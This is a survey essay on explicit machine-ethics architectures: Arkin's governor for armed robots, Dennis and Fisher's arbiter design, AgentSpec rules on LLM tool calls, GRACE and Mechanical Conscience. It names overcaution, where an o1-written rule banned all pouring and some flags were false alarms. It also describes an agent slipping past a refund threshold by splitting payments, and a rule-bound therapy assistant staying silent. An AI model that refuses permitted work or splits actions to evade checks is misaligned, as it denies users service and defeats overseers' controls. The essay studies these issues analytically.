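# Lessons from two decades of explicit machine ethics architectures

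## What explicit machine ethics set out to build

Machine ethics is the field of artificial intelligence research that tries to build ethical decision-making into machines. It is much smaller than AI ethics in general, which concerns how people design, sell and use the technology. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes machine ethics, which is about what machines do, from computer ethics, which is about what people do with their computers. From the mid-2000s, researchers built robots and programs with an ethics layer, a separate part that judges, ranks or blocks the agent's actions on ethical grounds.

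Allen and his co-authors had a practical reason for wanting to build ethics into machines. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, most of them working on one module, and often none of them can foresee how the whole will respond to something new. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and refused it. An employee heard his explanation and removed the flag. That refusal did little harm, but an automated medical system might one day refuse someone a life-saving operation, and for such machines Allen and his co-authors wanted "something more than traditional product safety". They set aside the question of whether a machine can really be moral. A year earlier, in *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach had described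 the aim as designing agents that act as if they were moral agents.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor, who in 2006 distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* later explained them to general readers. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, and even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that funds are available and often limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information about a situation, reasons about what to do, and can reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. Moor had to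 take his example of this kind from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor recommended building explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and he thought implicit ones were too modest a goal. In his view, the most serious objection to the project was that ethics depends heavily on common-sense knowledge, and computers had little of it.

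The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents has never been clear. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, objected that Moor's test requires inspecting the machine's internal logic, which may be too complicated for anyone to understand. They proposed a test that an outside observer could apply. It classes a machine as explicitly ethical if a theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory does, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always comply. A machine that cannot break the rule is implicit. Their concern was partly legal. Product liability law treats a toaster that electrocutes its user as defective, but a machine that has to interpret vague norms for itself needs something closer to a standard of due care.

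Under the second condition, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class a vehicle fitted with an ethical governor (a layer between decision and execution that can suppress an action) as merely implicit, even though the governor reasons over written prohibitions. An engineer who proved that a machine always obeys its rules would thereby remove it from the explicit category. That result may suit a court, but it is awkward for engineering because it would exclude several of the best-documented systems in the field. Most surveys of working systems have kept to Moor's sense, in which an explicit ethical agent is a machine that represents ethical rules or values and reasons with them.

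Dennis and Slavkovik argue in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that implicit agents are preferable to explicit ones where possible, because designers can then evaluate the moral choices while building the machine. Explicit reasoning is justified only where the setting is too complex or unpredictable to evaluate those choices in advance.

### Where the ethics comes from

A designer who wants an explicit agent must also decide how to build ethics into it. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) sorted the options into three approaches, and Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues still used this scheme in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) as the most influential one available.

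In a top-down approach, people choose a moral theory or code, such as utilitarianism or a professional rulebook, and translate it into a program. This makes the machine's behaviour fairly predictable, but moral principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none. Some are also impossible to compute in full, because the consequences of an action have no natural end. Wallach and Allen later concluded that top-down theorising is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", as quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book *Moral Machines*.

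In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from labelled examples of good and bad choices, from rewards, or through simulated evolution, so nobody has to write down an ethical theory. But the machine may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its training data. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, added that it is unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have. A hybrid approach combines top-down and bottom-up methods, for instance by fixing the relevant duties in advance and learning from cases how to weigh them.

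People kept writing rules despite the pessimism about whole moral theories. Allen, Wallach and Smit had already described the more modest route an engineer would take, treating ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. The program could never violate hard constraints, but it could stretch soft ones in pursuit of another goal. They called the likely result "bounded morality", meaning inoffensive behaviour as long as the situation is one the designers predicted, and this is a fair description of most of what followed.

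### From advisers to governors

The early systems mostly gave advice. Presentations at a 2005 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence described a program that learned how to apply duties to informed consent, a way of mechanising deontic logic (the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden), and a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. Wallach expected decision-support tools like these to dominate for some time. In 2009 Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech described a governor for armed robots, the earliest practical proposal of its kind, but did not test it on real robots. During the 2010s researchers began testing physical robots in laboratories. Alan Winfield's robots in Bristol, for example, simulated the results of their actions before choosing one. From 2015 Louise Dennis and colleagues also verified such designs using model checking,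 which automatically examines every possible run of a modelled system. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote that they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots as of 2019, all in constrained laboratory settings. Only one of these, GenEth, had learned its ethical principle from cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines in 49 papers, but they also counted designs that existed only as sufficiently detailed descriptions.

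Around 2020, researchers turned to agents that learn their behaviour by trial and error instead of having it programmed. A technique called shielding, published in 2018, prevents such an agent from taking actions that might violate a safety constraint, and in 2021 and 2022 Emery Neufeld and colleagues introduced supervisors that used explicit norms. By 2026, governors had been applied to both robot arms and language models. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a symbolic check of compliance. GRACE, a governor published in January 2026, can enclose agents of almost any design, and its worked example is a therapy assistant built on a language model. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line of descent from Arkin through Winfield and Dennis to these neuro-symbolic governors.

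### A common anatomy

Explicit machine ethics systems look very different, and it took some time for anyone to describe what they had in common. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) compared governors, GenEth, Winfield's simulating robots and ETHAN, a program that ranks emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. They asked what would make such systems hard to build even if the philosophical disputes were settled.

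They drew a general design from the comparison. An underlying system, which flies the aircraft or steers the robot, proposes its options. Several evidential reasoners then examine each option, each for a single ethical feature such as safety or privacy, and express their findings as logical statements or numbers. An arbiter applies the ethical rules to these findings and sends its judgement back to the underlying system. For a care robot, the option might be "enter the bedroom now". If the privacy reasoner reports that the patient is undressed and the safety reasoner reports no sign of a fall, the arbiter ranks waiting outside above going in. If the safety reasoner had reported a fall, the same rules could give the opposite answer.

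Dennis and Fisher wanted the arbiter to be declarative, meaning that its program states the rules rather than the steps for applying them. Such a program is easier for people to read and for verification tools to analyze.

The design is meant to divide up six practical demands. Ethical decisions involve several objectives at once. Human well-being may be the general aim, but nobody can write it down as a function to maximise, so designers substitute narrower features and then have to decide how to trade them off. Even one fairly simple care-robot study divided the space of choices into 13 regions, each with its own preference. The evidence also varies in kind. A simulator can predict a collision, but it is little help in establishing a risk to somebody's free will. The care-robot study's features included both "readiness", which depends largely on battery charge, and the far vaguer "good".

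Much of this has to happen in real time. A robot that must intercept a person walking into danger has fractions of a second to act, while a program that advises a committee may have minutes. The fourth demand, proactivity, is the ability to suggest a better action as well as block a bad one. Dennis and Fisher imagine a home-support robot whose owner smokes. Rather than veto the smoking or stay silent, the robot might check that the owner knows the risks and, if so, not raise the matter again.

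The remaining two demands concern the people who have to trust the machine. Scrutability means that they can find out how it reached a decision. Drivers put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but they are less likely to accept a lack of explanation from a system that has violated their privacy. Verifiability means that engineers can check the system to the standard they would expect of safety-critical equipment. Errors can enter when people try to express their values as rules and when programmers code those rules. Errors in the rules themselves leave a specification gap, a difference between the written rules and what their writers wanted, which checking the code against the rules will not find.

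Some of the demands conflict. Mathematical methods for optimising several objectives exist, but Dennis and Fisher thought they made systems harder to scrutinise and verify. They acknowledged that their own design solved none of the six problems. It helps mainly by showing where each should be handled: trade-offs and explanations belong to the arbiter, much of the time pressure falls on the evidential reasoners, and engineers can verify the arbiter and the reasoners separately.

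### The same parts around a language model

A large language model is a program trained on a lot of text to produce more text. It becomes a language-model agent when it acts in steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or a code interpreter. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies instructions, memory, tools and the loop in which the model acts. A guardrail is a component outside the main model that checks inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block or change them. Some guardrails are a few lines of code, and others are guard models, which are trained to classify text or actions as allowed or not.

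Suppose an online shop puts such an agent in charge of refunds, and a customer writes that a £45 kettle arrived broken. The scaffold gives the model the shop's refund policy, the customer's message and two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The model looks up the order and proposes a refund of £45. Before the refund is issued, a guard model rates the message for signs of fraud, and a short piece of code compares the proposed refund with the price paid and refers any refund above £100 to a member of staff.

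This example has all of Dennis and Fisher's parts. The model in its loop is the underlying system, and the refund is the option it proposes. The order lookup and the guard model do the evidential reasoning, since they turn a written complaint into usable statements, such as that the customer paid £45 and that the message is probably honest. The payment check is the arbiter, and its refusal is a veto. Because it can stop a payment but cannot suggest sending a new kettle, it is not a proactive arbiter.

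Other arrangements fit less neatly. A guard model may take in a whole conversation and return only "allowed" or "not allowed", so evidence and judgement come out of one step and there are no separate rules to read. The norms may also sit in the scaffold's instructions. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested this by adding a short "ethical framework" to the agent's standing instructions. One version told the agent to maximise overall welfare, even if that meant bending rules, and another told it to follow established rules whatever the outcome. The same model reads such a framework and chooses the action. It may well behave differently as a result, but no separate part judges what it does, so the framework is not an ethics layer.

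Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, call this merging the flattening problem. They describe an ordinary agent with two functions. One updates its internal state from the latest observation, $b_t = u(b_{t-1}, o_t)$, and for a language model that state includes the conversation so far. The other, the policy, picks the action, $a_t = \pi(b_t)$. Usefulness and ethics are both somewhere inside $\pi$, where nobody can inspect or correct one without the other. GRACE breaks $\pi$ into three stages:

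- a Moral Module works out by explicit logic which types of action are permissible;
- a Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, proposes a concrete action within those limits;
- a Guard checks the proposal and can reject it.

In the therapy example, the agent proposes to call a phone number because a patient is at risk of self-harm, and the Guard may reject the call if the number is not an emergency line. The order differs from Dennis and Fisher's because the agent learns what is permissible before it proposes anything, but the division of labour is much the same. The evidence for GRACE is still thin, consisting of worked scenarios and two proof-of-concept implementations. A full implementation and its evaluation are yet to come.

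GRACE is also unusual in being presented as an ethical system. Most guardrails enforce safety requirements or company policy. The shop's £100 threshold is similar to the daily limit on Moor's cash machine, so it is at best a sign of an implicit ethical agent. Critics made a similar complaint about the older laboratory robots, calling them "safety plus" machines. Winfield and colleagues replied that an act of protection is ethical because of the intention behind it, which in a robot's case is the designer's. That defence does little for the shop, which may simply intend to lose less money. If its policy allows no refunds after thirty days, and the kettle fails on the thirty-first because of a fault the shop knew about, the payment check will block the refund as intended, since it does not represent fairness to the customer.

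## How a veto layer stops an action

A veto layer sits between a decision and its effect. In the online shop, the model decides on a refund, but no money moves until the payment check has passed it. The best-known layer of this type is the 2009 governor for armed robots by Ronald Arkin's group, who named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) call it a "bolt-on" component. It connects the software that controls the robot's behaviour to the hardware that carries it out, so most of the robot can stay as it was.

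### The order of the checks

The governor examines only proposals to use lethal force. When the controller makes one, an evidence generator turns sensor readings, mission details and any outside intelligence into short logical assertions, for example that the target is near a medical facility. Arkin's group assumed that perception would be accurate enough to do this. The assertions go onto a "blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. The governor recomputes them for every new proposal, so permission for one proposal never carries over to the next.

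Next the governor fetches the rules in force. They come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers on a particular mission when they may use force. Each rule is a small record, which gives its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a description in English for the operator, and a logical form for the machine. The prohibition on attacking cultural property has this logical form:

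$$\text{TargetDiscriminated} \land \text{TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark}$$

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both assertions are on the blackboard, the prohibition's condition is true and the attack would violate it.

The checks run in a fixed order:

1. All the prohibitions must be false. If even one is true, the governor suppresses the attack without looking at the obligations.
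2. At least one obligation must be true. It is not enough that nothing forbids the attack, because something in the robot's orders has to require it.
3. The attack must be proportionate. The governor searches the possible ways of carrying it out for the one that does least harm to civilians and buildings, and gives up if even that harm is too great for the military importance of the target.
4. If the proposal passes, the governor lets it through. If not, the robot carries on with its mission without attacking, and the planning software and the operator receive the reason, so that they can replan.

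With $F$ for the set of prohibitions and $O$ for the set of obligations, the governor permits a proposed action $\rho$ only when

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f\Big) \land \Big(\bigvee_{o \in O} o\Big) \land \text{proportionate}(\rho)$$

Omitting an obligation therefore has the opposite effect from omitting a prohibition. If somebody forgets to write an obligation, the robot holds its fire when its commanders would have wanted it to attack. If somebody forgets a prohibition, the first check cannot detect the violation, and only the other two checks can stop an unlawful attack. A governor with no rules would never permit force, because it does so only when at least one obligation is true.

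Arkin and colleagues thought ordinary predicate logic was enough for the veto layer because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. They expected applications in healthcare and close personal relationships to need deontic logic and deeper reasoning.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's group tested a prototype on an unmanned aircraft in a simulator called MissionLab and reported two scenarios in detail. In one, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery is inside the area where the mission permits attacks, and the controller proposes one. The evidence generator puts four relevant assertions on the blackboard: the target is within the permitted area, the robot has identified it with confidence, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark, since the system counts a cemetery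 as one. The second and fourth assertions trigger the prohibition on attacking cultural property. The attack therefore fails the first check, and the governor suppresses it and sends the planning software the rule that blocked it.

Most people would agree with the outcome, though perhaps for a different reason. The rule protects the place and does not mention mourners. If the soldiers had been carrying the coffin along an open road, this prohibition would not have applied, and the aircraft would have held back only if another rule covered the case.

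In the other scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the convoy itself as a target, and one obligation requires engaging enemy convoys, so the governor goes on to test proportionality. It checks each possible way of attacking against the prohibitions again. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid it, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It eventually finds an option that spares both buildings but may kill anyone in the taxi. No available option removes all risk to civilians, and the governor permits this one.

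In the taxi case, the hard moral judgement was in a table that set the acceptable level of collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity. The table allowed none at the lowest level and any amount at the highest. Arkin's group said that both these values and the damage estimates were purely hypothetical. Different values in the table would have saved the people in the taxi without any change to the governor's logic.

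The demonstration showed only that software could apply written prohibitions to a proposed action, stop the action and name the rule. The researchers had set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, which made the governor's effect easy to see. They expected a real system to have ethical limits built into the controller as well. Two simulated scenarios cannot show how often the governor would block a lawful attack or permit an unlawful one.

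### Is a governor doing ethics?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) objected to the idea itself. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, he called the comparison with Watt's governor dangerously misleading, partly because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its speed kept within limits, but an army wants to win, and a working governor will sometimes stop its robots from doing something useful to the army. Matthias thought this conflict made effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

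Matthias also denied that moral behaviour consists of correcting deviations from a known right answer, as a feedback device does. He thought this picture leaves out conscience and dissent. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), published in German as *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he gave the examples of some Germans under the Third Reich who saved lives by refusing orders and some soldiers in the Arab Spring who refused to fire on their fellow citizens. He said a machine would have fired. Arkin's governor can refuse a command that breaks its rules, which an ordinary weapon cannot do, but it cannot object to the rules themselves. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* similarly uses Arkin's design as its example of a system that falls short of moral autonomy because it lacks a motivational component.

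Matthias's third complaint was that Arkin had failed to distinguish between laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. In the interview he cited two of the rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin quotes in his book. One protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, and the other makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory. Matthias read the second rule as including airliners. The example is less damaging than he supposed, because the governor checks prohibitions first, so a robot that recognises an airliner as civilian will not fire on it. But the order of the checks only resolves conflicts between a prohibition and an obligation, always in favour of not firing, and does not make a badly drafted military order a moral principle.

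Arkin answered critics of this kind by saying that he had never promised general moral competence. In a debate over whether to ban autonomous weapons, Arkin (2015) wanted them used only on missions narrow enough for the "bounded morality" that Allen and colleagues had described. His examples were clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter, in wars between states and alongside human soldiers. He had already limited such robots to specialised missions and to "the so-called war after next" in an article written before his 2009 book came out and published on the website of The World, an American radio programme.

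The reply seems right for a bounded legal task. A device that reliably stopped unlawful attacks would be worth having even without a conscience, though the lack of one would be a reason to give it a more modest name. But Arkin and colleagues weakened the reply by also believing that the design would generalise to homes and healthcare, where written rules settle much less. The reply also fails to address the conflict of interest, since a narrow task gives an army no more reason to want its own weapons restrained.

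### Intercepting tool calls

Language-model agents offer a convenient place for a gate, because every tool call passes through the scaffold, where ordinary code can inspect it before anything happens. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing the rules that such code enforces. A rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check when the event occurs, and what to do if they all hold. Their introductory example concerns an agent with access to a bank account, whose user asks it to send $100 to Bob:

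```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If Bob is the user's son, the condition is false and the payment goes ahead. If the agent has picked a different Bob, perhaps a new colleague, it has to stop and ask the user. A rule can instead specify one of three other responses: end the task, carry out an action prepared in advance, or report the violation to the language model and ask it for a different action. In LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, the checks run before each action, after each result comes back, and when the agent declares the task finished.

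Much like Arkin's governor, AgentSpec tests a proposed action against explicit conditions and can stop it before it has any effect. But their defaults are opposite. Arkin's governor blocks an attack unless an obligation calls for it, whereas AgentSpec allows any action that no rule catches. That is probably unavoidable for a general-purpose assistant, since nobody could write an obligation for every harmless request, but it means the system permits any dangerous action the rule-writer overlooks.

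Wang and colleagues first tried their rules on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it 750 risky instructions from a public benchmark, 30 in each of 25 categories. Whenever a rule flagged a program, the researchers inspected it themselves and decided whether it could run. Added up over the categories, their counts come to this:

| Outcome | Instructions |
|---|---|
| The agent ran no code | 328 |
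| A rule flagged the program and the inspectors stopped it | 275 |
| A rule flagged the program and the inspectors let it run as harmless | 58 |
| No rule flagged the program, in two categories where it lacked the requested fault | 58 |
| No rule flagged the program, in the other categories | 31 |

The paper's main claim is that AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases. The counts support this if we exclude the two categories in which the programs lacked the requested fault, since the rules flagged 333 of the remaining 364 programs, or about 91%. But the inspectors cleared 58 of those 333, so roughly one flag in six was a false alarm. These did little harm because researchers read every flagged program, but automatic stopping would have turned them all into false refusals. Of the 31 programs the rules missed, 22 leak information through a side channel.

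The results for robots and cars look even better. Without the rules, an agent controlling a robot carried out unsafe instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79% of those likely to break things. With them switched on, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law.

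These figures show that a person who knows the danger in advance can write a rule that stops it. Wang and colleagues wrote the original rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks, and took the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios. For a harder test, they had OpenAI's o1 write the rules for code and robots after seeing a tenth of the cases, then tried those rules on the rest. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples. For the robot, they report a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, which would mean that the rules were right about nearly everything they blocked but missed almost three in ten of the unsafe actions. However, elsewhere they describe the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped. One of the robot rules was much too broad. Asked to prevent dangerous pouring, o1 banned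 all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. The hand-written rule used a list of things that may get wet. For driving, where o1 saw no examples, its rules prevented the offence in five of the eight scenarios.

Checking a rule's conditions added little delay. It took between one and three milliseconds, in tasks that lasted about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 seconds for the code agent. These times exclude the response itself, and a rule that calls for user inspection has to wait for the user.

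### GRACE and the case for a separate moral module

AgentSpec tests an action after the agent has chosen it. GRACE, the governor from Jahn and colleagues, brings in the norms before the choice as well. Its three modules act in turn:

$$\Phi_{\text{perm}} = \mathrm{MM}(o_t), \qquad a_{\text{prop}} = \mathrm{DMM}(\Phi_{\text{perm}}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{Guard}(a_{\text{prop}}, \Phi_{\text{perm}}, o_t)$$

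MM is the Moral Module, DMM is the Decision-Making Module, $o_t$ is the latest observation, $\Phi_{\text{perm}}$ is the set of permissible types of action, and $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the agent's proposal. Each module keeps its own memory, which the formulas omit.

The argument for separating the modules starts from the flattening problem, in which a single decision function merges usefulness and ethics. Jahn and colleagues argue that this causes four problems. Nobody can tell on what grounds the agent decided. Norms the agent has absorbed only implicitly tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision have no rule or reason to challenge, and engineers cannot test the ethics without testing the entire agent. With a separate moral module, a critic can at least point to the rule that produced a bad decision and ask for a different one.

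In the worked example, a therapy assistant begins with two rules: protect sensitive information, and follow a patient's explicit wishes, which take priority if the two conflict. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals the patient's location, which the Moral Module requires the assistant to protect under the first rule. The assistant therefore cannot give the location to the emergency services, and it does nothing. The Guard approves the inaction because it discloses no sensitive information.

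A human overseer, whom GRACE calls the Moral Advisor, then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above protecting information. The correction is effectively one readable line, so anyone can see what it changed, but it comes after the first patient has gone without help.

Suppose another message contains the same threat and a request not to intervene. The duty to report overrides privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore classifies both reporting and not intervening as permissible, and leaves the choice to the agent. The Guard's check on the phone number matters only if the agent decides to report.

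Jahn and colleagues chose the messages and rules to illustrate the design, and they warn against reading the example as support for using AI in therapy too soon. They have two proof-of-concept programs, one for agents that learn by trial and error and one for language models. The planned evaluation will measure how much the moral guidance reduces usefulness and adds computing time, how reliably the agent keeps to its norms, and whether real overseers can correct it.

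### The case for trained-in values

The main alternative is to train values into the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles to guide the training. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback has worked in practice in systems such as Claude and GPT-4. But they worry that it may not capture complicated values robustly, and that neither method produces a justification anyone can inspect. They also cite Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from the public, which predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases.

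The best argument for training is its coverage. A rule applies only to cases that match its conditions, whereas a trained disposition has some effect on everything the model does, including which actions it proposes. The AgentSpec experiment incidentally produced evidence of this. On 328 of the 750 risky instructions, the agent ran no code, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent rejecting the instruction. So the model apparently rejected more of the risky instructions before any rule applied than the rules and inspectors went on to stop.

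GRACE's second patient is another example. The module settled the easy conflict and passed the hard one back to the agent, so the patient's safety would have depended on the language model's judgement. A model without decent values would be a poor choice for that job, however good the governor around it. Better rankings would reduce the number of such cases but would be unlikely to eliminate them, since Jahn and colleagues think it infeasible to write exhaustive rules for therapy.

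By contrast, the trained refusals were erratic. The agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, but it ran code for all 30 that asked for biased programs. The rules flagged 27 of those 30. The rules often caught requests that the model failed to refuse, and this seems the most practical reason for adding a separate layer, since a second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first.

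How much a veto layer's failures differ from the agent's depends on how the layer is built. A line of code that compares an amount with a limit works so differently from a language model that the two are likely to fail in different cases. A moral module that relies on a similar model to decide whether a message reveals a risk of self-harm may misread the same messages as the agent, and would then add little protection. Present evidence seems to support using both training and a separate layer. Training prevents more of the mistakes, and a separate layer makes some of the remaining ones visible and correctable.

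### When stopping is the wrong answer

Arkin's governor treats inaction as safe. In Arkin and colleagues' formal description, replacing an unethical attack with no response guarantees a permissible result. This is a reasonable assumption about most attacks but a bad one about care, as the silent therapy assistant shows. No module malfunctioned in that case, but the rules in force permitted the assistant to stay silent even though silence was the harmful choice.

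Smaller versions of the problem appear in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In one unsafe task, a robot has to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The rule stops the robot just before it pours, which saves the laptop, but the task ends with the robot holding a full mug. The driving rule that o1 wrote stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. A person had written a gentler rule for the same purpose, which adjusted the distances at which the car followed, gave way and overtook.

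That second rule does more than veto, and most of the designs allow for this. Arkin's algorithm has one constructive branch, in which the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner if a target has surrendered or is wounded. The formal description also allows the governor to swap a forbidden action for an acceptable one, but in the prototype the aircraft just resumed its mission after a suppressed attack. AgentSpec can run a prepared action or send the problem back to the model, and GRACE's Guard can ask for a new decision or suggest an alternative.

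Both of AgentSpec's remedies have drawbacks. Preparing an action in advance requires somebody to foresee the situation. Asking the model again needs no such foresight, but it relies on the judgement of the system that made the bad proposal. The people who write a plain veto need only recognise what is wrong, which is usually easier than saying what would be right.

### Harm spread over many steps

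Suppose a customer asks the online shop for £270 in refunds, though the shop owes them nothing, and the agent sends the money as three £90 refunds for separate items. Each is below the £100 threshold, so the payment check lets all three through. A single-action veto was enough in the laptop example because the pouring caused all the harm at once, but here no single payment looks wrong.

*Mechanical Conscience* makes this its main criticism of the earlier tradition. Governors and consequence engines, it argues, judge individual actions or short plans, while a series of locally correct decisions can add up to an unacceptable course. It proposes a filter that scores each action by how badly it violates a set of norms. If $\phi_i$ is positive or zero when norm $i$ is satisfied and negative when it is violated, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of the norm, the score for a state $x_t$ and an action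 $u_t$ is

$$\Psi(x_t, u_t) = \sum_i \alpha_i \max(0, -\phi_i)$$

The filter does not simply allow or block. It looks for an action close to the proposed one with a lower score, so a robot might take a slightly wider path instead of stopping. The system also keeps a running total of the scores, giving less weight to later steps if the designer wishes:

$$G_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \Psi(x_t, u_t)$$

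The paper calls this total "mechanical guilt". A supervisor could watch it rise as small violations accumulate, a buildup that separate yes-or-no decisions would not reveal. If the filter looks several steps ahead, it can also avoid an action that is acceptable now but leads to a violation later.

The refunds would still get through, because an action that satisfies every norm scores zero, and adding zeros gives zero. If the only norm is that a refund must not exceed £100, three payments of £90 have a total guilt score of zero. Catching them requires a norm that applies the limit to the total paid to one customer, which the second payment would break. But an ordinary veto could enforce that norm just as well. AgentSpec's conditions can already include the history of the current task, so preventing this kind of harm often requires a rule about the total rather than a new kind of filter.

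The experiments in *Mechanical Conscience* are small simulations and not conclusive. In the most informative one, four agents cross a shared space to reach their own goals. Without regulation, they came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Filtering each agent by its individual norms reduced this only to 17.9%. Adding norms about the distance between pairs reduced it to 3.1%, and a further norm against deadlock reduced it to 2.4%, while the rate of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. This is good evidence that checks on individual agents can miss harm that arises between them, but little evidence about harm that builds up over a single agent's own steps.

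Other designs already judged whole courses of action to some extent. Arkin and colleagues paired their governor with an "ethical adaptor", which uses a model of moral emotions to change the robot's behaviour in response to the consequences of its actions. *Mechanical Conscience* itself credits shielding with evaluating sequences, because shields can enforce rules about order and time. In GRACE, the permissible types of action describe extended courses such as reporting a risk of harm, which may take several calls and messages. The Guard, however, has to judge one step at a time, often before anyone can know how the course will end. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings it can only estimate whether a step belongs to a permissible course. A phone call to an emergency number is easy to judge, but an agent's request to look up one more customer's address could begin either a delivery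 or a leak.

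## Turning a situation into facts that rules can use

A rule such as "do not harm a patient" has no effect until the system has decided that the person in the room is a patient and that the proposed action would harm them. The second decision is usually harder. Waking a patient at night for a tablet is unpleasant, but letting them miss the dose may be worse, and the rule does not specify which counts as harm. Evidential reasoning decides this by turning sensor data or text into the statements that rules refer to.

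### Certainty and thresholds

Arkin's group specified this step in their 2009 governor. For each thing the robot notices, its perception software supplies a pair $(p, \lambda)$, where $p$ is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and $\lambda$ is the certainty of the classification. Before the mission, people set a threshold $\tau$ for each class. If the certainty reaches the threshold, the target counts as "discriminated" and the governor can apply its rules. If it falls short, the robot may not attack but can take steps to become more certain, which Arkin and colleagues contrast with "shooting first and asking questions later".

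The threshold turns the robot's certainty about a target into a yes or a no, and the rules use only that answer. If the threshold is 0.9, certainties of 0.91 and 0.99 lead to the same assertion. But if those figures are accurate, the robot is wrong about one target in eleven at 0.91 and one in a hundred at 0.99. Raising the threshold means fewer mistaken attacks but more missed targets, so whoever sets it is making a moral decision.

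A threshold also gives no protection against things the robot fails to notice. If the aircraft in the funeral scenario had identified the soldiers but not the cemetery, the prohibition on attacking cultural property would not have applied, just as if the rule had been missing.

Dennis and Fisher quote Arkin's group as saying that accurate identification of targets was "a major assumption of this research", and point out that the group's scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. By 2012 Arkin and colleagues were also saying that such accuracy was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to overtake people eventually, through faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data shared from many vantage points. These advantages should help a robot work out where things are and what they look like, but they would help less with intentions, since a sharper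 picture of a man with a rifle may not show whether he is a soldier or a farmer guarding his sheep.

### Facts that people typed in

Most of the other early systems relied on a person to supply the facts. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27% of the machines in their survey, about 13 of 48, processed input automatically. The rest needed a user to prepare the input by hand in some way. About 36% of the machines took cases written in logic, 21% took numbers, 30% took some form of language and 34% took sensor data, often simulated. A few accepted more than one kind.

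Their summaries of individual systems show how much of this work was left to the user. SIROCCO finds principles and past cases that bear on a dilemma in engineering ethics, but someone must first rewrite the dilemma in the Ethics Transcription Language. Ethel, which monitors whether elderly patients take their medication, needs an overseer to enter when each dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours the harm would take to reach its maximum. W.D. is based on the duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross. Its user rates how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and the program recommends the action with the highest weighted total.

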